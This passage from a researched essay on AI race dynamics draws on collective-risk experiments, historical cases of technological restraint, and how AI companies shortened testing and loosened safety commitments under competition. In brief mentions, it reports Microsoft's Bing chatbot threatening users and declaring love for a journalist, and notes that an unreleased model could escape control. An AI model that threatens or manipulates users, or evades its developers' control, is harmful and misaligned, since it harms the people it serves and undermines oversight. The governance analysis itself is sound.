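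The paper's reanalysis of the human data is more useful. The rival's last move was again the best predictor of a player's next move. But even when combined with the player's own last move, the gap between the players, the risk level and the round number, it predicted moves only slightly better than chance. The human players also varied far more than any of the language models, so an average Unsafe rate of 56% describes few of them well.

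### A target that the whole group must reach

In other experiments, the whole group shares the danger. The best-known design comes from *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008). *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later study that reran part of it, describes the rules. Six people receive €40 each, and in each of ten rounds they can each pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reaches €120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, everyone faces a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of losing what they have left, depending on the group.

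A fair share is €20, which leaves each player with a certain €20 if everyone pays. If nobody pays, each can expect to keep €36 at a 10% risk, €20 at 50% and €4 at 90%. The group is clearly better off reaching the target only at 90%. Milinski and colleagues found the most success at that level, though only about half the groups reached the target. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* reports that most of the groups that failed in the experiment missed by a small margin, and calls this the worst possible result. Their members had paid most of the money needed and still risked losing what they had left.

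People therefore contributed more when the danger was greater, whereas greater danger had no such effect in the race between 60% and 90%. But clearly telling all six players that they faced a 90% chance of losing everything did not guarantee success. The theory of assurance games predicts this, since a player who expects the others to fall short has no reason to contribute.

In a 2020 experiment reported in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, groups did better when members could tell each other how they felt and what they expected. The messages helped by keeping cooperative players contributing when the group fell behind, but they did not sway players who were determined to leave the contributing to others.

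### Known and uncertain thresholds

Groups can succeed much more than half the time when they know exactly what they must do to be safe and can make pledges first. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had 400 students in Germany play one of four versions of a game in groups of ten, with ten groups per version. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and up to ten more at €1. Every chip bought paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, a catastrophe cost every member €15. Before buying, students proposed a group target and announced how many chips they would buy themselves, but neither was binding.

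When the threshold was exactly 150 chips, eight groups out of ten avoided the catastrophe. All ten did in a version where the students knew the threshold but knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20. In the other two versions, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and a spinning wheel picked it after everyone had bought their chips. All 20 of these groups suffered the catastrophe. Sixteen had bought so few chips that it was certain, and the other four faced at least an 80% chance of it.

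The students in the last two versions understood the danger. They proposed higher targets than the students who knew the threshold, about 166 chips instead of 150, and pledged slightly more, but they bought about half as many. When the threshold was known, 98% of students bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, compared with 18% to 25% when it was uncertain.

Each student's incentives explain the collapse. Suppose the group is one chip short of a known threshold of 150. An expensive chip then costs the buyer €1 and saves that buyer €15. If the threshold is instead equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by only 1 percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, or €0.20 with the ordinary payment of €0.05. The same chip is worth €2 to the ten members together. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore turns an assurance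 game into a prisoner's dilemma, in which the group would gain from a purchase that no member has a financial reason to make.

A narrower range makes each chip count for more, so cooperation should return once the range is small enough. With these prices, the theory puts the dividing line at a range of 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with five ranges and ten groups for each:

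| Threshold | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Students who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it completes the target | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the 145 to 155 version, the six groups that weren't certain to avoid the catastrophe still had at least a 30% chance of doing so. In the 140 to 160 version, every group suffered it, so a difference of five chips at each end of the range separated partial success from complete failure. The results for the exact threshold and the widest range match those from 2012 so closely that they probably come from the same groups, so the new evidence comes from the three versions between them.

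AI developers are closer to the students who faced the wide range. Nobody knows how capable or how badly tested a model has to be before releasing it causes a catastrophe. A cautious developer therefore lowers the chance of disaster by an uncertain and perhaps small amount, but bears the full loss from its delay. Evaluations that showed more precisely where the danger begins could change that, but they might have to be very precise. An agreed limit on capabilities would not have the same effect by itself, because slightly exceeding a negotiated limit doesn't trigger a disaster.

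The size of the loss matters too, and neither experiment varied its average. If the catastrophe had cost each student €100 instead of €15, one more chip would have been worth €1.05 even if the threshold could have been anywhere between 100 and 200. In theory, the students could then have cooperated despite the uncertainty. A developer that expects a catastrophe to destroy far more than its profits might be in the same position. Some knowledge of a threshold also seems better than none. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, which summarises later experiments of this kind, reports that groups cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with no threshold.

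As with the promises in the release game, students kept their pledges when doing so served their own interests. Even then, two groups with an exact threshold failed, each because a single student bought far fewer chips than promised.

### Private messages and public announcements

None of these experiments varied what players knew about each other's knowledge. *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (2014), by Kyle Thomas, Peter DeScioli, Omar Haque and Steven Pinker, reports four experiments that did, with 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. Each participant played a butcher or a baker, who could work alone for a small, certain profit or earn more by making hot dogs and buns with a partner. A player who tried to cooperate lost out if the partner worked alone.

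All the players making the decision knew that working together would pay well that day, but they learned different things about their partners:

- **Private knowledge:** the player had no idea whether the partner knew.
- **Shared knowledge:** the player knew that the partner knew. In one version, the player also knew that the partner knew this.
- **Common knowledge:** a loudspeaker announced it to everyone.

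In the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015), Thomas puts the rate of cooperation at about 15% with private knowledge, 50% with shared knowledge and 85% with common knowledge. The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* gives similar rates of about 10% with private knowledge and just under half with shared knowledge.

This is the best experimental support for the idea that announcing a danger publicly could achieve more than telling each developer about it separately. In both the shared-knowledge and common-knowledge conditions, players knew the facts and knew that their partners knew them, yet announcing the facts by loudspeaker raised cooperation by about 35 percentage points. Common knowledge wasn't necessary for cooperation, however, since half the players risked cooperating without it.

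However, players in this game have no temptation to cheat, because a baker gains nothing by not making buns when the butcher is making hot dogs. Thomas writes that the players face "a knowledge problem rather than a motivation problem". In the release game, developers face this kind of problem only in the middle region.

People also have to recognise when something is common knowledge. In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) asked participants to judge what characters in short stories knew about each other. When two neighbours watched a car crash together, participants were 88% confident, on average, that the characters knew about the crash. They were still 73% confident about beliefs nested six levels deep. So people seem to sense that a public event is common knowledge without thinking through each level.

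Participants sometimes attributed shared knowledge to characters who didn't have it. In stories where one character had learned of the event without the other's knowledge, 23% of answers still endorsed beliefs nested to any depth (each knows that the other knows, and so on). After a private conversation, an executive could similarly assume that a rival company knows how worried everyone is when it doesn't. The participants were judging fictional characters, though, and had nothing to lose by being wrong.

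### The Intelligence Rising games

Role-playing games resemble the AI race more closely but provide much weaker evidence. In Intelligence Rising, participants play through possible futures of AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 of these games over four years. Recurring patterns include races that destabilised the simulated world, difficulty in reconciling the interests of companies and states, and a crucial role for international cooperation in avoiding catastrophe.

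Such games can reveal moves that a two-choice model leaves out, and they let participants feel the pressure of a race. But a facilitator's account of recurring patterns can't show what caused them. Testing whether shared knowledge of the danger slows a race would require comparing many games that differ only in what the players know. The rules also have to specify how dangerous AI is and what cooperation achieves, so when a game ends in disaster after cooperation fails, the outcome may be due as much to those rules as to the players. The 43 games, run over four years, are better treated as a source of ideas to test than as experiments.

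### From volunteers to companies

Perhaps the biggest difference between these experiments and the AI race is that the volunteers were told the risks. They read that the maximum risk was 60% or that the threshold was 150 chips, and they had little reason to doubt it. AI developers have no such trusted source, and they disagree about the danger. Disbelief can't explain why Barrett and Dannenberg's students bought too few chips, so a race between AI developers doesn't by itself prove that they doubt the danger. Success in the laboratory carries over to AI developers less easily than failure does, because developers would first have to agree on facts that the experimenters announced.

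The stakes were also small. Players in the race competed for £2, and those who suffered a setback still received their £2 fee for taking part. Barrett and Dannenberg gave every student an extra €20 that they could not spend on chips, so that nobody would lose their own money. These experiments don't show how people would act if they stood to gain billions or lose their lives. Larger stakes might make them think harder about the danger, or make the prize more tempting. People who fail to distinguish a 60% risk from a 90% one when playing for a few pounds might well tell them apart at a company with risk analysts and months to decide.

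Students and online workers also decide for themselves, while the head of a company answers to investors and a board. Companies deal with each other repeatedly, can sue each other, and care about their reputations. Some of these differences should make cooperation easier than in an anonymous 20-minute game, but pressure from investors could make it harder. The success rates of 50%, 80% or 85% therefore cannot be used to predict how often real developers would cooperate.

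Comparisons within an experiment are more likely to hold outside the laboratory. The loudspeaker and the private message concerned the same profitable opportunity, and the exact and uncertain thresholds had the same average. The large gaps in cooperation therefore show that it can matter a great deal whether news is public and whether a threshold is known exactly, even when choices are otherwise similar. The gaps are also in the direction that theory predicts, which gives some reason to expect them outside the laboratory too.

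A closer test of the proposal to slow down together would combine a race for a prize with a catastrophe that strikes both players. Experimenters would tell some pairs about the danger privately and others publicly, and let some pairs talk before choosing. With the payoffs of the release game, the public announcement should make a large difference at q = 4% and almost none at q = 2%. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest extending their own race with features such as monitoring, liability and a coordinated slowdown, to see whether any of them stops one Unsafe move from leading to another.

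## Earlier technology races and what knowledge of danger changed

People in earlier technology races, unlike laboratory volunteers, had to work out the danger for themselves and often had far more to lose by stopping. Arguments about AI often cite four cases: the atomic bomb project after Germany's had failed, the 1974 pause in some genetic engineering, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, and the 1963 ban on nuclear tests above ground. Useful questions about each case are what people knew about the danger or their rival, whether each side knew that the others knew it, what they gave up by holding back, and how anyone could check that others were holding back too.

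### The atomic bomb after Germany dropped out

Fear of a German bomb was the main reason American scientists pushed for their own, according to *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), a secret memorandum from the bomb project's Chicago laboratory. In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton warned that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs by 1943. At about the same time, Germany's leaders decided that a bomb would take too much effort and gave it no priority.

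British intelligence had concluded by the end of 1943 that the German atomic programme was making no real progress, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, would not accept this as final. In November 1944, eight months before the first American test, an Allied intelligence mission captured papers in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific leader, later called them irrefutable evidence that Germany had no atomic weapons, in a passage quoted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*.

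The work went on, and according to The New York Review of Books (2005), the physicist Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left because of the news. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls that the intelligence chief at Los Alamos forbade him to tell anyone why he was going, and that he agreed to say he was worried about his wife in Poland. His colleagues therefore couldn't learn that he had decided the project had lost its purpose. Knowing this might have led others to speak up.

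Secrecy doesn't explain everything, though. Rotblat concluded from conversations before and after he left that most of the scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. Of those with qualms, many were curious to see whether the bomb would work, some hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He wrote this forty years later and had left the project himself, so he may have judged the others harshly.

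A meeting at Los Alamos in early 1945 somewhat supports his view. In the Nuclear Museum's *Robert R. Wilson’s Interview*, recorded in 1982, the physicist Robert Wilson says about twenty people met to discuss why they were still building a bomb when the war in Europe was nearly won. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, advised against the meeting, then came and dominated it. The open discussion gave the group a new reason to continue. They agreed to finish the bomb and demonstrate it before the United Nations was formed, because they thought a peace organised without knowledge of the bomb would be worse.

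In the release game at q = 4%, a developer that learns its rival is holding back will hold back too. The United States, by contrast, carried on without a German rival because the bomb was still valuable. It might end the war with Japan, and Rotblat remembered Groves saying in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. The money already spent also created pressure to continue. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, calculates that the project spent over a hundred times as much in its last three years as in its first three. He quotes the physicist Leo Szilard recalling that James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, said Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars.

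Franck and his colleagues also looked ahead to a race with the Soviet Union. They thought every country would dread nuclear war so much that "only lack of mutual trust, and not lack of desire for agreement" could prevent a deal, which makes the situation an assurance game. The physicist Niels Bohr wanted to tell the Soviets about the bomb before using it, but Winston Churchill refused. Soviet spies had been reporting on the project for years, but the Americans didn't realise how much the Soviets knew, and they lost the chance to build trust by telling them about it. Ord doubts that anyone can say how much Bohr's plan would have helped.

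Ord also warns that AI differs from the bomb in important ways. Governments built the bomb as a weapon during a total war, whereas companies are developing AI in peacetime. Their employees can also leave and explain why much more easily than Rotblat could. The knowledge that changed in 1944 was about a rival, so we can learn little from it about how people respond to evidence that their own technology could kill them.

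### A race against missiles that did not exist

The Soviet missile force that the United States raced against in the late 1950s was mostly imaginary. After the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched two satellites in 1957, many Americans feared a "missile gap". The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this fear by announcing in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing the missiles. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a declassified CIA history by Parkinson and Potter, reports that the agency's analysts accepted his claim as fact that June.

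The history compares the forecasts of Soviet launchers in an intelligence estimate of February 1960 with the numbers that analysts later established:

| Date | Actual number | Intelligence agencies' forecast | Air Force's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The analysts reasonably inferred from the Soviets' continued testing of their first missile, the SS-6, that they meant to deploy it widely. But in 1960 a working group examined about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the test range. CIA analysts calculated that a large programme might need up to 500,000 construction workers, whom someone should have noticed. The Air Force replied that American intelligence was missing the evidence. Parkinson and Potter observe that the dissents in the next estimate served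 the short-term interests of the military services that wrote them.

Belief in the missile gap faded as new kinds of evidence arrived. Satellites began photographing Soviet territory in August 1960, and in 1961 a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, told Western intelligence that the gap was a hoax. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), an intelligence estimate from that September, put the Soviet force at only 10 to 25 launchers. Its explanation was that the SS-6 was too cumbersome and the Soviets were waiting for a better missile. The Air Force disagreed and put the figure at about 50.

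Correcting the mistake did not end the race. The United States went on to build more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles by 1967, and the Soviet Union also built a large force. By then both had other reasons to build, including each other's real missiles.

The same thing could happen with AI if a developer exaggerated how close it was to a breakthrough. Its rivals would find the claim harder to check, because satellites can photograph a launcher but not an unreleased model. Evaluators embedded at the developer might do better, if rivals trusted their reports. Companies do eventually reveal their capabilities when they release a model, whereas Khrushchev could keep bluffing without launching a missile.

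### Whether talk of an AI race creates one

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argue that describing AI development as a race can be dangerous whether or not a race is under way. If governments and companies believe that the winner will gain a decisive advantage, they may cut corners on safety, treat cooperation as weakness and see rivals as enemies. Those rivals then have good reason to speed up, so a race begins even if there was none before.

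In the release game, for example, a developer at q = 4% holds back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. Suppose both put that chance at 60%, and a year of speeches about winning lowers it to 40%. Both now release early, although neither the danger nor the prize has changed. At q = 2% the speeches would make no difference, since both would have released early anyway. The argument therefore matters most for developers who would hold back if they trusted each other.

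The usual reply is that the competition is real, and developers do gain customers and revenue from stronger models. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that the race between the United States and China will probably intensify as part of their wider rivalry. In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that faster AGI development could make relations between the powers more stable. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accept that some of the competition is real, and mention China's stated ambition to lead in AI and companies' competition for scarce researchers.

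However, countries in a real rivalry can still be wrong about how fast the other side is moving, as the false belief in 140 to 200 launchers during the Cold War shows. *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (2023), an essay on Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb, adds that inflated estimates of Soviet abilities helped those who wanted an all-out hydrogen bomb programme. Justifying haste therefore requires evidence about the rival's actual progress.

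The essay also gives a reason not to regret every race. It suggests that without the American project, the atomic bomb would have come several years later, but several countries would probably have built it at about the same time. A delay in AI could similarly leave more developers at a similar level, which is dangerous in several of the models discussed earlier. But the extra years before the bomb might also have allowed time for an agreement.

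### The pause in recombinant DNA research

By 1974 biologists could join DNA from one organism to DNA from another to make recombinant DNA. They often grew the result in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. That July, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. Berg and his colleagues also called for an international meeting early the next year.

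The letter's eleven signatories had little evidence of harm, and wrote that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". But the letter was well suited to creating common knowledge. It appeared in a journal that everyone in the field read, so each biologist could assume the others had seen it. Four of the signatories, Herbert Boyer, Stanley Cohen, Ronald Davis and David Hogness, had done some of the recombinant DNA work the letter cited, so rivals could see that leading researchers were accepting the same limits.

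The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that many scientists protested but everyone observed the pause. Since nobody inspected the laboratories, this can only mean that no breach came to light. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California. They replaced the pause with a system in which riskier experiments needed stronger containment, such as sealed laboratories or bacteria too weak to survive outside them. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned this system into rules for the researchers it funded.

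The pause also required little sacrifice, since it lasted about seven months, covered only some experiments, and came when hardly any industry was waiting to sell the results. Compliance slipped once there was more to gain. In 1977 a group at the University of California, San Francisco, was competing with Harvard researchers to clone the insulin gene. Its scientists knew the rules and knew that their rivals did too. Nicholas Wade reported in *Science* that September that the group had used a carrier for the gene that the National Institutes of Health had not yet certified. The group destroyed the clones and repeated the work with a certified carrier.

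An earlier attempt at self-restraint had failed because one laboratory refused, even though there were only a few to persuade. In early 1939 Szilard asked other physicists not to publish research on nuclear chain reactions, in case it helped Germany. Ord recounts that Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway, in March and April. On 29 April German officials held a secret meeting on nuclear fission, and a secret project followed.

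Like the biologists of 1974, AI companies work in a field led by a small number of people, most of whom know each other. But the biologists depended on public grants that an agency could withdraw, while a frontier developer depends on investors and customers who want the next model, so it would lose much more from a seven-month pause than the biologists did.

### The Montreal Protocol and DuPont

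In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, disputed the evidence. In the mid-1970s it publicly promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed they were harmful, but DuPont itself would judge when the evidence was good enough.

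British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. In 1986 DuPont supported international limits and said substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. On 4 March 1988, DuPont's chairman still told US senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Eleven days later, an international panel reported that ozone had already declined over much of the northern hemisphere. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs altogether.

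The timing of the last step suggests that evidence mattered. But DuPont's earlier change came before scientists had established that CFCs caused the hole, and it had a commercial explanation. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that DuPont expected to do well from regulation because it was well placed to sell the substitutes. These cost more than CFCs, so few customers would buy them unless every producer had to stop selling CFCs. DuPont also earned only about 2% of its revenue from CFCs.

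Governments also had strong reasons to act. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that, even if no other country took part, the cuts would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it well over $1 trillion in benefits, mostly from preventing skin cancer. This puts the United States in the region of the release game above 5%, where holding back is best whatever the others do. The treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it, which gave more reluctant countries a reason to join. In 1990 its members also set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for the cuts.

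Compliance was fairly easy to check because few companies made CFCs and governments had to report production and trade. Scientists could also measure the gases in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again.

The analogy with AI is weakest on substitutes. People who bought refrigerators didn't care which gas kept their food cold, but people who buy AI models want them to be capable, and much of the danger comes from the same capabilities. A safer model that worked just as well would be a true substitute, but an AI developer can't promise one in five years as DuPont did. The developer's models also bring in most of its revenue, so it has no other business to fall back on.

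### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

Open-air nuclear tests spread radioactive dust, or fallout, around the world. In 1954 an American test in the Pacific contaminated Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. In 1961 researchers in St Louis reported rising levels of radioactive strontium in baby teeth. Both superpowers understood the danger, and each could read what the other's scientists wrote about it.

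Shared knowledge of the danger of fallout did not produce lasting restraint. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 without a treaty, but the Soviets resumed in September 1961 and the Americans followed two weeks later. Fallout was as dangerous in 1961 as in 1958, but relations between the powers had worsened, and none of them had promised to stop for good.

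The negotiators' main difficulty was detecting tests. Instruments outside a country could pick up the debris and shock waves from a test in the air, but a small underground explosion could look like an earthquake. The United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, and by early 1963 it was asking for seven visits a year. The Soviets, who suspected spying, offered no more than three.

In August 1963 the three governments signed a treaty that avoided the problem. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground, so no inspectors were necessary. The preamble mentions the wish to end radioactive contamination, and the treaty largely achieved this for its members. But it also let them keep developing weapons, and they carried out hundreds more tests underground. France and China refused to sign and went on to test in the air. Fallout was one reason for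 the treaty. Another was the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, which had made both superpower leaders keener to reach an agreement.

An AI agreement could run into the same limit. A public release is easy to see, like a nuclear test in the air, while training and internal deployment are harder to see, like tests underground. If developers agreed only to delay releases, they could continue to race internally. Moving nuclear tests underground removed most of the fallout. Keeping a model inside the company would reduce misuse by the public, but the model could still escape control or speed up research on more dangerous models.

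### Comparing the cases and choosing them

| Case | What people knew | Whether each side knew the others knew | Cost of holding back | How anyone could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1944–45 | Germany had no bomb | Only partly, because of secrecy | A weapon against Japan and power over the Soviet Union | Intelligence on Germany, but no agreement to check |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Harm was possible but unproven | Yes, from a published letter | Some experiments delayed by months | Colleagues might notice a breach |
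| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | CFCs threatened the ozone layer | Yes, from published science and negotiations | Modest once substitutes were in sight | Production records, trade rules and air samples |
| Test ban, 1963 | Fallout was spreading worldwide | Yes, from published science and negotiations | Modest, because underground tests continued | Instruments outside the country |

In the three cases of restraint, the danger was public knowledge and holding back meant giving up fairly little. Both conditions were different for the atomic bomb, so the comparison can't show which mattered more. Barrett and Dannenberg could change one feature of their experiments at a time, but historical cases usually differ in several ways at once. Comparisons within a single case are more informative. The biologists' rules were just as public in 1977 as in 1976, but a larger prize led one group to break them.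 The superpowers knew about fallout throughout, yet their restraint collapsed in 1961 and returned in 1963 in a form that required them to give up less and was easier to check.

The choice of cases also makes restraint look easier than it is. Suppose 5 of 20 attempts to hold back a dangerous technology had worked. If people remembered all 5 successes but only 1 of the 15 failures, restraint would seem to work five times out of six, when the true rate was one in four. Szilard's failed attempt in 1939 and the failure of restraint on biological weapons are both much less famous than Asilomar. The United States gave up its biological weapons programme in 1969, and a 1972 treaty banned such weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union assumed that the Americans were cheating and secretly expanded its own programme.

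Looking only at well-known cases can also hide successes, because technologies that people quietly avoid get little attention. Grace lists human cloning, geoengineering and nuclear energy among the valuable technologies that safety or ethical concerns have slowed, often with no agreement between countries. Her list is evidence that such concerns can slow a technology despite economic pressure. But she chose these examples because they were slowed, so they can't show how often concern is enough. Many also involved laws, public disapproval or high costs, and few had several well-funded companies releasing a new version every few months.

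## How AI developers have released models under competition

Frontier developers release new versions every few months, with well-funded rivals close behind. If competition makes them less careful, the clearest signs would be that a company changed a release date because of a rival or tested a model less than its earlier ones. Motives are harder to establish, because much of the evidence comes from anonymous employees and the companies have reason to deny cutting corners.

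### GPT-2 and the first staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs. OpenAI published only a small version at first because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

OpenAI wasn't selling GPT-2, so it lost little by delaying the full release for nine months, but it faced pressure from groups copying the model. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the same month, two researchers from Brown University published their own copy of the full-sized model. OpenAI said in November that it had kept to its original plan even though others had released larger models, and that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Competition therefore doesn't seem to have brought the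 release forward, but by then similar models were already available, so withholding GPT-2 would have had little effect.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the Allen Institute for AI also followed OpenAI's cautious approach by adopting similar staged releases, though they too had little to lose by waiting.

### The response to ChatGPT

TIME reported in 2024 that Anthropic had finished a first version of its chatbot Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly to avoid setting off a race. Few outsiders knew this at the time, so rivals could not respond to the delay. In November 2022, according to Kevin Roose in The New York Times, OpenAI's executives worried that another company would release a chatbot first and told staff to get one ready quickly. OpenAI released ChatGPT about two weeks later, calling it a research preview meant to collect feedback.

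Google announced a capable chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 but let the public try it only in narrow demonstrations. In December 2022, Google executives told staff that mistakes would hurt the company's reputation more than a start-up's, according to CNBC. But within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, managers had declared a "code red". The New York Times reported in January 2023 on a company presentation that proposed to "recalibrate" how much risk Google would accept and to speed up product reviews. Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February and opened it to the public in March.

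Nico Grant and Karen Weise reported in the same newspaper that two Google employees who reviewed AI products had tried to stop the launch of Bard, and that the head of their group, Jen Gennai, had softened their assessment. Gennai said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added more risks. Google said it had released Bard only as a limited experiment because of such debates.

Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023, using a model from OpenAI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance", referring to its rival Google. In long conversations, the chatbot threatened some users and declared its love for a journalist. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions. The company said it hadn't fully foreseen such long conversations and could improve the product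 only by letting people use it.

Google's case is the best evidence of the three that competition brings release forward, because it allows a comparison over time. Google had held its chatbot back for more than a year, then changed course within weeks of ChatGPT's launch. But Google also saw from ChatGPT that the public would tolerate a chatbot that made mistakes. A company can learn from a rival's release, as in Choi and colleagues' model, so Google may have changed course partly because it thought the risk was lower. Google was also worried mostly about embarrassment, so its decision is weaker evidence of what a company would do if it feared a catastrophe.

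### Shorter testing at OpenAI

OpenAI spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. For GPT-4o, released in May 2024, the main tests for catastrophic risks took one week, according to The Washington Post. Employees told the newspaper that managers had pressed them to meet the launch date, and that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. A member of the testing team said the tests were sufficient but that this was not the best way to do them. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

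The timing of GPT-4o's launch is some evidence of a competitive motive. OpenAI presented the model on 13 May, the day before Google's annual developer conference, and The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI executives had wanted to go first.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's staff and outside groups now had days to test new models, when they would once have had months. It cited eight people familiar with the testing. One person testing OpenAI's next model, o3, had less than a week. The sources blamed pressure to keep up with rivals. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

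Automation could explain part of the reduction in testing time, since a week of automated tests may cover more than a month of manual ones. It is a weaker explanation for the complaints of outside testers, who need time to design new experiments when a model behaves unexpectedly. Testing at OpenAI clearly became shorter, but how much competition contributed is less certain, because apart from the May 2024 date, the evidence is what insiders said about their managers' motives.

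### Rules that depend on rivals

Four days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI published a new version of its *Preparedness Framework*, its rules for testing and releasing dangerous models. The *Preparedness Framework* allows OpenAI to change its own requirements if a rival releases a highly dangerous system "without instituting comparable safeguards", but only if OpenAI has rigorously confirmed what the rival did, judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces it publicly, and keeps its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Rodriguez (2026), presenting an episode of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, paraphrases the rule as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well", which leaves out all four conditions.

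The reasoning behind the rule is sound for misuse that a rival's model already makes possible, but not for loss of control, where each poorly guarded model adds to the risk. OpenAI's second condition should rule out the loss-of-control case, but OpenAI decides whether an increase in risk is meaningful. If five companies each added half a percentage point of risk and dismissed it as negligible, together they would add 2.5 points.

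OpenAI also takes rivals into account less visibly, when its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of staff, decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The group considers the risk that other companies' models already create, and the four conditions do not govern this judgement. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the AI governance research group GovAI, finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all indicate that they consider risk relative to competitors' models. If each aimed only to stay slightly safer than the most careless company, that company would in effect set the standard for everyone, as the least restrained player does in Polborn's model.

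According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, promised that the company would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. Anthropic added an exception in October 2024, six months before OpenAI added its own. A footnote said Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small.

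Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained that tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that no company could provide the strongest protections alone. The company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, and an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers thought the company had broken its word.

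In place of the old promise, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains commitments that depend on what competitors do. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
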